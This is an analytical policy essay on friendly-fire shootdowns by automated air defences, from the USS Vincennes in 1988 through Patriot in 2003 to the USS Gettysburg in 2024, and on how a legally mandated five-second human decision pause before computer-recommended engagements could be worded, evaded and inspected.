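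The Patriot system was probably wrong much more often than two times in eleven. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were even a hundred, alongside nine real missiles, more than nine in ten ballistic-missile tracks were false. Some of the reported tracks may be duplicates of one false track shown on several screens, and a false track does not always lead to a recommendation to fire. Still, the software or the crews must have discarded nearly all of them. Crews were therefore probably less ready to follow the system when it was wrong than the two shootdowns suggest.

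The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors help before any alert appears and don't require anyone to make a judgement in seconds, but they work only if battery crews know where they are and pilots stay inside them.

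### An undertrained crew

Hawley traces the shootdowns to problems that began well before 2003. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, without anyone checking whether people could do that job. Commanders and instructors then taught crews to trust the system. Patriot had also misidentified friendly aircraft in exercises before the war. In one, according to CBS News, it would have shot down all four F-16s in a formation if the missiles had been real.

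Hawley thought the crews had learned drills rather than judgement. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the Army's training for the same reason, writing that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". Such a crew may have the authority to refuse a shot but does not know enough to use it.

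For a crew like that, a mandatory pause would add little human control, because the crew would not know what to look for.

In October 2004 his team recommended that the Army redesign the command system so that soldiers make the final decision, and that it develop crews with much more expertise. The first recommendation led to experiments with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post that would take over the firing decision from the two people in the battery's van. Hawley hoped the center would improve soldiers' understanding of the airspace, but he noted that the Army still had to show that the center could act quickly enough.

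The Army found it easier to change the equipment than the training. Its courses now cover incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews how to query the system to confirm or refute its labels, a check that Alpha's officers made and Echo's crew did not. Hawley thinks the most important change is the Army's acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong. But the courses did not become much longer, and the Army still moves people to new posts before they are truly proficient.

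In one project, his team trained soldiers from a Patriot unit with deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases with feedback. The results were positive, and units can now buy the extra training equipment. But he wrote in Armed Forces Journal that there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which he considered the most important part.

Hawley wrote that friendly-fire errors like those of the war were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, and that the crews had not reached their training goals beforehand. In 2017 he reported that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He also doubted that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon, because the job demands constant vigilance and a broad understanding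 of the situation, and people are very poor at maintaining both.

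## Aircraft misidentified by warships and fighters, 1988 to 2026

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew misidentified the aircraft even though their ship's computer held accurate data, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 followed incorrect information from their system.

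### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The ship carried Aegis, which was then new to combat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), draws on tapes that recorded the ship's radar measurements and the buttons the crew pressed.

Bandar Abbas served both airliners and the Iranian air force. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late.

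| Time (GMT) | Distance from the ship, in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The radar detects the airliner |
| 06:50 | 40 | An operator reads a military IFF code, and the crew hear that the aircraft is an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Rogers holds fire while the airliner climbs through 10,000 feet |
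| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | The last radio warning goes out, and a sailor begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 9 to 10 | Rogers fires, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers, the captain, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and endorsed Fogarty's findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

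The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, but the sailor who coordinated information on tracks kept announcing over the ship's internal circuit that the plane was losing height and gaining speed. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude. His air-defence adviser had the correct figure on his own console, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the climb. The adviser passed on the sailor's report without looking. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

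Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against the automation. That fits the altitude error, since human reports prevailed over accurate data. But the adviser's mistake was failing to check the display, not distrusting it. Skitka's students similarly failed to check their gauges, though the source he trusted too much was a colleague.

A machine also contributed to the original mistake. The military code that led the crew to call the aircraft an F-14 appeared briefly on a separate IFF console. The operator had to adjust that console by hand to follow a moving aircraft, and had left it set to the distance of the airfield. Investigators thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The airliner was sending a civil code, but military aircraft could send it too. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified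 the airliner as civilian, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people.

Nobody has fully explained why the crew reported that the airliner was descending. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever contradicts it. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. She found that two ships had probably given the airliner different track numbers, 4474 and 4131. Aegis automatically kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who called up 4474 would then have read the Navy aircraft's altitude. The sailor may instead have mistaken the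 airliner's falling distance for falling altitude.

Whether a second look would have helped depends on which explanation is right. Looking again could have exposed the error if the sailor misread the screen, but if he had the wrong track number, entering it again would have seemed to confirm his reading.

### The pause Rogers took

Rogers had in effect already imposed a pause. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. That gave the crew about two more minutes, more than twenty times the minimum pause ARI proposes. They spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and a sharp turn at 30 knots made the ship heel. Meanwhile, the evidence for an attack seemed to grow because the aircraft did not answer warnings and then appeared to descend.

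Five more seconds would have added little evidence. The airliner was climbing at roughly 1,500 feet a minute, so it would have gained about 125 feet, which is hard to notice in a reading of around 13,000. An operator who checked the console could have seen that the aircraft was far too high for the reported descent, but the crew already had time to check. Crowe put the interval between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds.

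Outside contact did not help either. Rogers had told his superiors that he faced an F-14, and they agreed to his plan to fire provided he warned it first. The nearby frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft and had better information. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, specialists on the Sides recognised the airliner's commercial code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired, but their captain did not learn of this until minutes after the airliner had fallen into the sea. The news could hardly have reached Rogers during a five-second pause, though it might have during a pause of a few minutes.

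Waiting longer would have been somewhat risky if the aircraft had been an attacker. The aircraft covered about half a nautical mile every five seconds, and Crowe thought Rogers was close to the point where his missiles would no longer be useful. Rogers could probably have waited another five seconds, but not several minutes.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the decision. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could have attacked from its true height and was flying towards the ship without answering warnings. If Crowe was right, Rogers would still have fired after a pause that corrected the crew's mistake.

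### USS Gettysburg

In 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a friendly jet while defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of Yemen. Air Force Times reconstructs the night from a heavily redacted 152-page investigation that the Navy released in December 2025.

The Truman launched strikes on Yemen at about 17:00 GMT on 21 December 2024. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to intercepting drones and missiles. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to express concern.

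Several things went wrong as the jets came back. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a change of watch in the cruiser's combat information centre, a malfunction in the ship's IFF system and a fault in the radar of the aircraft watching the area from above. The cruiser also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land. The new watch did not know that the IFF system had failed, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

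The returning F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 23:25 and 23:26 the ship fired one missile at each of two jets. The two airmen in one jet ejected just before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

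The material the Navy has released shows that Aegis failed to mark friendly aircraft as friendly and that the crew believed the IFF and data link were working. It does not show whether Aegis recommended either shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. This resembles an error of omission, since the crew treated the lack of a friendly signal as information about the aircraft when it was a symptom of broken equipment.

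Some people may have known the jet was friendly, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote the article from unnamed sources before the Navy released its findings. He says one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

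The official findings do not confirm these details but are consistent with the general picture. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

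Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". If they are right, lack of time was not the main problem, and a pause would have helped only if it had prompted somebody to speak. An operator with doubts might use five seconds to call out a warning, particularly if the whole watch can see a countdown. But the operator also has to know that a warning is welcome, and the captain has to be able to hear it.

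The Gettysburg's second launch is evidence against relying on a short delay, because it went ahead up to about a minute after the first. A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" came during the engagement, but the published timeline does not show whether it came before the second launch. The strike group's battle watch captain, whose job included monitoring the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

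A much longer wait would probably have shown what the aircraft were, since they were preparing to land on the carrier. But a captain who believed cruise missiles were approaching could not have waited that long. ARI's exemption for incoming munitions could also have removed the pause, as in the Tornado case.

The cruiser Gettysburg had also had little practice with the Truman. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes, so its watch did not know when or by what route the jets would return. Knowing this would have given the operators a reason to doubt the missile label before any countdown started.

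### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

The losses of 2026 involve newer systems, but the public knows much less about them. On 1 March, friendly fire brought down three US F-15Es over Kuwait within minutes, and all the airmen ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that most observers at first blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. But two days after the shootdowns, the Wall Street Journal cited anonymous sources who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Kuwait and the United States acknowledged friendly fire without saying how it had happened.

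Despite the New Lines headline, no published evidence shows that AI selected the targets. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, there may have been no machine recommendation. New Lines asks whether all three jets failed to answer an IFF query. Three independent transponder failures within minutes would be a remarkable coincidence, so the problem was more likely in the shooter's equipment or how the shooter used it. It is unclear whether a few more seconds would have corrected the problem.

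On 4 December, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, US Central Command attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", following Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. The Pentagon was then replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Central Command's assessment is preliminary. The command has not named the type of aircraft responsible or the weapon, or confirmed that a missile hit the F-16 (Pavithran, 2026, *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*).

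Iran's central military headquarters said that another American F-16 had fired a missile. A spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards then called that account false and wrote that US forces had carried out a "limited and precise strike" on their own jet, a comment that Arora, in *US F-16 pilot ejected near Strait of Hormuz after 'incorrect targeting'*, reads as sarcasm. Iran has published no evidence for either version.

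A pause that starts with a machine's recommendation also suits fighters poorly, because a pilot may choose the target and use the computer only to identify and track it. The rule might then never apply, even if the pilot has accepted a wrong identification. Congress would have to decide whether a computer's identification counts as a recommendation.

### Software designed years before

*Machine Failing* traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to how the Pentagon buys software. In the "waterfall" method, a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. The sailors or soldiers who will use it comment mainly at the end, when changing the design is expensive, so confusing displays and known hazards can remain when the system enters service.

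The article's best evidence on Aegis is that its display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, had used its forerunners on ships in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he wanted the display to include this rate, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss over it, but Aegis went to sea without it. Operators had to work out the change themselves by comparing altitudes from different moments. Crowe did not look into how the system had been developed, but he also recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

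Government auditors criticised Aegis testing in a report published three weeks after the accident. They had finished their interviews in March 1988, before it happened, so their criticism did not come from hindsight. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, crews in the tests could guess roughly when and from where the targets would come.

*Machine Failing* tests its explanation against two established theories. "Normal accidents" theory holds that accidents are inevitable in very complex systems with little slack between steps. The reassigned track number looks like such an accident, though the designers could have made Aegis alert the operator to the change. Research on "high reliability organisations" emphasises experience and a culture of learning from mistakes. This also fits the Vincennes to some extent. One of its tactical officers reportedly disliked computers and used his screen for sticky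 notes. Rogers had also moved his most experienced air-defence officer to the seat beside him and a less experienced officer had taken over the old post, which weakened the check on reports from below.

The Gettysburg case supports the software explanation in part. A Navy official said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Eyer says the Navy gave the ship software with faults it had not disclosed to the crew. But more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet. Faulty software made the mistake more likely but not inevitable, and the missed training and the silence of the watch help to explain why it happened on that ship.

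The article compares three accidents with one success, a set of planning tools for the 2021 Kabul airlift that developers had improved with frequent feedback from users. Those tools did not fire weapons, so the comparison provides little evidence about how often a weapon developed in the same way would shoot at the wrong aircraft.

The argument's point about the display is the most useful one for mandatory pauses. With a clear "climbing" arrow beside the track, Rogers could have seen the contradiction in a second or two. Without one, his crew had to find two readings and subtract one from the other during a gun battle. This supports Viteznik's call for certification before purchase and suggests that a legal minimum of five seconds will help more on some consoles than on others.

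### How the Army and the Navy ran their systems

Kahn and colleagues put more weight on how organisations use a weapon. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy's Aegis had similar functions, but the Navy preferred human decisions and assigned several qualified officers and sailors to identify each track. They could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews who got no reply to have as many aircraft as possible investigate the contact.

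The comparison shows that a service's habits can make operators rely more or less on the machine. It does not show which habit is safer, because nobody has compared each service's accidents with the number of engagements and doubtful tracks its crews handled. The 1991 manual dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy had trained that crew. The Gettysburg's crew relied on an IFF system that had been failing for weeks, although the Navy supposedly favours human judgement.

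Involving more people did not guarantee more checking. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information centre challenged the F-14 label. The captain relied on his adviser, who relied on the sailors reporting to him, and each could assume that somebody else had looked at the data. A pause would give such a team more time, but everyone may leave the checking to others unless procedures assign one person to check the altitude or the IFF equipment.

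The Navy's 1991 manual also states that if time is short and there is no correct IFF response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Eyer describes a similar rule on the night the Gettysburg fired, when ships under attack were to kill anything they could not positively identify as friendly. A mandatory pause would leave that rule in place. If a ship's IFF has failed, the contact may still be unidentified when the five seconds end, and the crew's instructions would still be to shoot.

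## Whether a delay can be written into a rule that holds

When a pause ends, a crew follows its rules, so the wording of a rule on delay matters as much as the length of the delay. Governments have so far described the kind of human decision they want, but not how long it should take.

### What the rules require now

The main American rule is DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if it chooses and attacks targets by itself once activated, and as semi-autonomous if a person has to pick the specific targets. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive does not specify how much is appropriate.

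In June 2026 President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the updated policy.

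The Pentagon has already changed its doctrine on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That sounds like veto mode. Under the doctrine, the speed of future war may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine is about the future.

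The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the directive's phrase into law and require that operators have ways to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The article mentions no minimum time and no duty to approve each shot, so a system that fires unless a supervisor vetoes the shot could meet all of these requirements. The House bill that Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs introduced in July also accepts oversight as an alternative to approval.

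Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final defence bill in November. Democrats won both chambers that month. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill that supplied most of the committee's language on autonomous weapons, so he could reintroduce that language if the final text drops it.

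On 21 November, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of such an instrument (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Press accounts of those elements mention no minimum time to decide.

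About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. States that can't agree on whether the instrument will bind them seem unlikely to agree on how many seconds their air defences must wait before firing.

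### The 1987 requirement

Congress has required a human decision in missile defence before. In 1987, during the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for a shield against Soviet missiles, it barred federal agencies from planning, funding or supporting any command system for intercepting ballistic missiles early in their flight that would let the defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley quotes the provision as section 226 of Public Law 100-108, which seems to be a mistake. In the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-180* (1987), the requirement is in section 224, and section 226 restricts the deployment of anti-ballistic missile systems.

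The wording is stricter than today's directive in one respect, because "affirmative" rules out veto mode, where an operator can approve an attack by doing nothing. The provision also applied to planning and funding, so it could stop a design before anyone built it.

But it set no minimum time, and it did not say how many shots one decision could cover. Crowe's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, from the same year, set a military requirement that the design allow "an appropriate man-in-the-loop decision time for weapon system activation". The planners expected about 4,700 warheads in the first wave of a Soviet attack. If activation was the only human decision, one approval could have released thousands of interceptors.

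In Hawley's experience, the undefined standard of "positive human control" had "little impact" on how developers built air defences or how crews used them. He cites the 1987 provision as the legal background, but the text he quotes covers only strategic defences against missiles in early flight. Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, so his experience is better evidence about undefined phrases than about that law.

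A rule that requires a five-second delay is much harder to evade than one that requires "positive human control", because an inspector can check the weapon's records to see whether five seconds passed. But a crew can wait five seconds without exercising any judgement, unless the rule also specifies what must happen during the delay.

### What ARI's proposal leaves undefined

ARI has published a policy proposal, not a draft statute, so gaps are to be expected. Congress would have to fill them, and some ways of doing so would defeat the proposal's purpose.

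One gap is in the proposal's scope. ARI proposes a five-second window before "autonomous lethal engagement", but Viteznik's imaginary officer on the destroyer approves each strike, so she is using a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. A rule limited to autonomous engagements could therefore miss the person Viteznik most wants to slow down. Congress could avoid this by covering any lethal engagement that a computer recommends, however the Pentagon classifies the weapon.

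Congress would also have to define when the clock starts, and each possible starting point has a weakness. Viteznik evidently means it to start when the machine makes its recommendation, but software can produce a recommendation before anybody has a reason to look at it.

| The five seconds start when | How they can run out without a proper look |
|---|---|
| The radar detects the target | The operator sees only one unlabelled symbol among many |
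| The software classifies the target | The label changes in the fourth second, leaving one second with the new label |
| The software recommends engaging | The contractor has programmed an early, provisional recommendation for every unknown track |
| The operator opens the track | The operator opens it and then turns to something else |

Detection is the worst point at which to start the clock. The crew of the Vincennes had the Iranian airliner on radar for 425 seconds before the captain decided to fire, so a five-second clock that started at detection would have made no difference. Starting when the operator opens the track comes closest to measuring attention, but a busy operator might not open a real missile's track in time. A reasonable compromise is to start the clock when the recommendation and the evidence for it are on the operator's screen, and to restart it if the label changes.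 The rule would need to limit restarts, because otherwise a real missile whose label kept changing could keep the battery from firing at all.

Congress would have to specify whether the weapon fires or holds when the delay ends, because a contractor could reasonably build either. Viteznik evidently wants it to hold until somebody approves, but the words "minimum decision window" would also fit a countdown to automatic launch. If the crew is incapacitated or overwhelmed, a weapon that holds may miss an interception, while one that fires may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

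Even a rule that requires approval has a loophole. If the pause is five seconds, an operator could approve after one second, and the software could store that approval and launch when the pause ends. The operator would then have spent only one second deciding. To prevent this, the console would have to ignore approvals until the pause ends, while accepting a refusal at any time. An approval should also lapse if the system's label for the target changes before launch.

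A rule that required only a five-second delay would allow a screen that showed nothing but a missile symbol and a countdown. In the accidents of 1988, 2003 and 2024, crews needed to know whether a track was climbing, how fast it was going and whether their own IFF equipment was working. ARI wants interfaces that show the basis for a recommendation, but lists this as a condition separate from the minimum window. The Senate draft's phrase "adequate monitoring data" is no more precise.

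The text also doesn't specify whether one pause can cover several targets. If an operator approves a list of twenty after a single five-second wait, each target gets a quarter of a second. Requiring a separate approval for each target would prevent that, though in a raid it could use up the time the crew needs to defend itself. Two missiles fired at one aircraft could reasonably share a pause, but launches at two different jets, like the Gettysburg's, should not.

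### Waivers that become the normal way to fire

ARI would exclude defensive systems where any delay is "incompatible operationally". Read strictly, this exclusion is narrow, since most weapons can tolerate some delay. But the services and contractors that want an exclusion also have the performance data, and they could claim that almost any air-defence system qualifies.

Commanders' waivers could exempt more cases from the rule. Viteznik models the notice to Congress on procedures such as the one for covert action, which involve relatively few decisions by senior officials, while a battery under drone attack may fire dozens of times in a night. Commanders won't write to Congress about each shot, so they would probably ask for one waiver to cover a whole region for as long as the fighting lasts. To argue mission necessity, they could cite the new targeting doctrine, which already predicts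 that the speed of war may require full autonomy.

Congress could limit exceptions to the rule by naming the excluded systems in the law and making every waiver expire after a set number of days. It could also require commanders seeking a renewal to report how many engagements took place under the last waiver and how many of them were mistakes. Legislators would then at least know if, for example, nine in ten shots were fired under waivers.

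### A rule that a crew can obey to no effect

Suppose Congress enacted this sentence: "No autonomous weapon may engage a target until five seconds after recommending the engagement to a human supervisor." Suppose also that a friendly jet is flying home at night, its transponder has failed, and an air-defense battery's software misidentifies it as an anti-radiation missile.

| Second | What happens |
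|---|---|
| 0 | The console shows a missile symbol, a predicted point of impact and a countdown |
| 1 | The operator, whose training was to trust the system, presses "approve", and the software stores the answer |
| 2 to 4 | The operator answers a radio call, and the screen shows nothing new |
| 5 | The battery fires at the jet |

The battery has complied fully with the rule. Its records show a five-second window and a human approval, much like the log entry in Viteznik's destroyer example. The rule would have allowed the same shot even if the operator had pressed nothing, since it requires only a supervisor and a delay.

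A better rule might read like this:

1. The weapon may fire at a target only after an authorised operator has approved that target. Without an approval, it holds fire.
2. The five seconds start when the operator's screen shows the recommendation and the evidence listed in point 3. They start again, once, if the label changes. The console accepts a refusal at any time but no approval until the five seconds have passed.
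3. The screen shows the target's current speed, height and rate of climb, any IFF replies, and whether the IFF equipment is working. It also shows what at least one source that played no part in the label reports about the target, or a warning that no such source is available.
4. Each command has one effect. A command that prepares a launcher never approves a shot.
5. Testers regularly present crews with false targets among real ones, without telling them which are which. Crews and systems that fail cannot go on duty until they pass.

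Under this version, pressing early has no effect. The screen shows an object moving at the speed of a jet and a warning that no independent source confirms the missile label. In the illustrative case where the radar detects a jet at 25 kilometres, the crew still has about 46 seconds after the pause, so the operator can hold fire and ask headquarters.

The operator may still approve at the sixth second. On-screen figures help only a crew that knows how broadly the software defines a missile. The redraft also leaves the rules of engagement unchanged. A stricter version could require operators to record their own judgement before they see the label, as in the experiments where people judged first.

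Point 3 is the hardest to satisfy because the source has to be independent. Two Patriot batteries with the same radar fault are not independent of each other, and a missing IFF reply is not independent evidence if the software used it to produce the label. Independent confirmation usually has to come from a radar aircraft, a flight plan or a visual sighting, and the battery may not have any of these within five seconds. The warning at least keeps the operator from mistaking a lack of evidence for confirmation.

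Point 4 addresses the failure of the 2003 standby measure, in which an order that sounded like preparation released an automatic shot. The fix takes no extra time, and the Army has already made much the same change to Patriot with its Weapon Safe control.

Point 5 matters most for crews who learn to wait without looking. A five-second count could easily become another of the rote drills that Hawley criticises in the Army's training. He found that crews err particularly when tests go off script, so testers would have to vary the false targets and include enough real targets that a crew could not pass by refusing everything. They should use simulators or disconnect the launchers, because a crew on live duty that suspects a test might hold fire against a real missile.

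The number of tests matters too. A crew that wrongly approves a quarter of all false targets still has about a 6 per cent chance of making no mistakes in ten tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a crew wrongly approves fewer than one in twenty, testers would need about 60 false targets in a row with no wrong approval. A unit could spread these tests over several months of training, though they would take time that crews now spend on other things.

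The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What an inspector could learn from the logs

The Senate draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would help an inspector understand the machine's mistakes. To check a pause, the inspector would also need records of when the recommendation appeared, which data the operator opened, what they pressed and when, and how many other tracks were waiting.

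Such logs could quickly expose some abuses, such as shots fired too early, approvals of whole lists and waivers that never ended. If the console also recorded presses on the locked button, an inspector could see that an operator had tried to approve after one second. Operators who knew this would soon stop pressing early, so the record of early presses would be most useful in its first weeks.

Response times are harder to interpret. If nearly all approvals come within a fraction of a second after the button unlocks, the operators may be just waiting for the button, or they may have finished a careful check in three seconds, as practised operators sometimes can. Comparing easy and difficult tracks is more useful, because operators who take as long over an obvious track as over a doubtful one are probably not examining either.

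The refusal rate can mislead even more. Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and each crew refuses 10.

| | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused | Wrong shots fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that checks the evidence | 8 of 10 | 2 of 990 | 2 |
| Crew that refuses at random | Probably 0 of 10 | About 10 of 990 | About 10 |

Both crews have a refusal rate of 1 per cent, but one prevents eight wrong shots and the other almost none. An inspector could tell them apart only by knowing which recommendations were wrong. In combat, nobody may find out what a destroyed target was, or whether a track that vanished had been real. The planted targets in point 5 avoid this problem because the testers know the answers. If Congress instead set a minimum refusal rate, crews could meet it by refusing a few good shots.

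Logs also cannot show whether an operator understood the data on the screen, or whether a commander had made it clear that refusals would harm an operator's career. Inspectors would have to interview crews to find out, preferably without their commanders present.

The records also have to exist. Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes accident almost second by second from the ship's tapes, but according to Riggs, none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. A rule could require a working recorder before a battery may use any automatic mode, though a commander facing incoming missiles would surely waive that requirement first.

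Foreign inspectors could not tell from outside whether a battery was in approval mode or veto mode, and a software update could remove the pause overnight. To check, they would need access to classified logs and code, which states rarely share even with allies. A treaty requiring a five-second pause would therefore depend mostly on each government inspecting its own forces.
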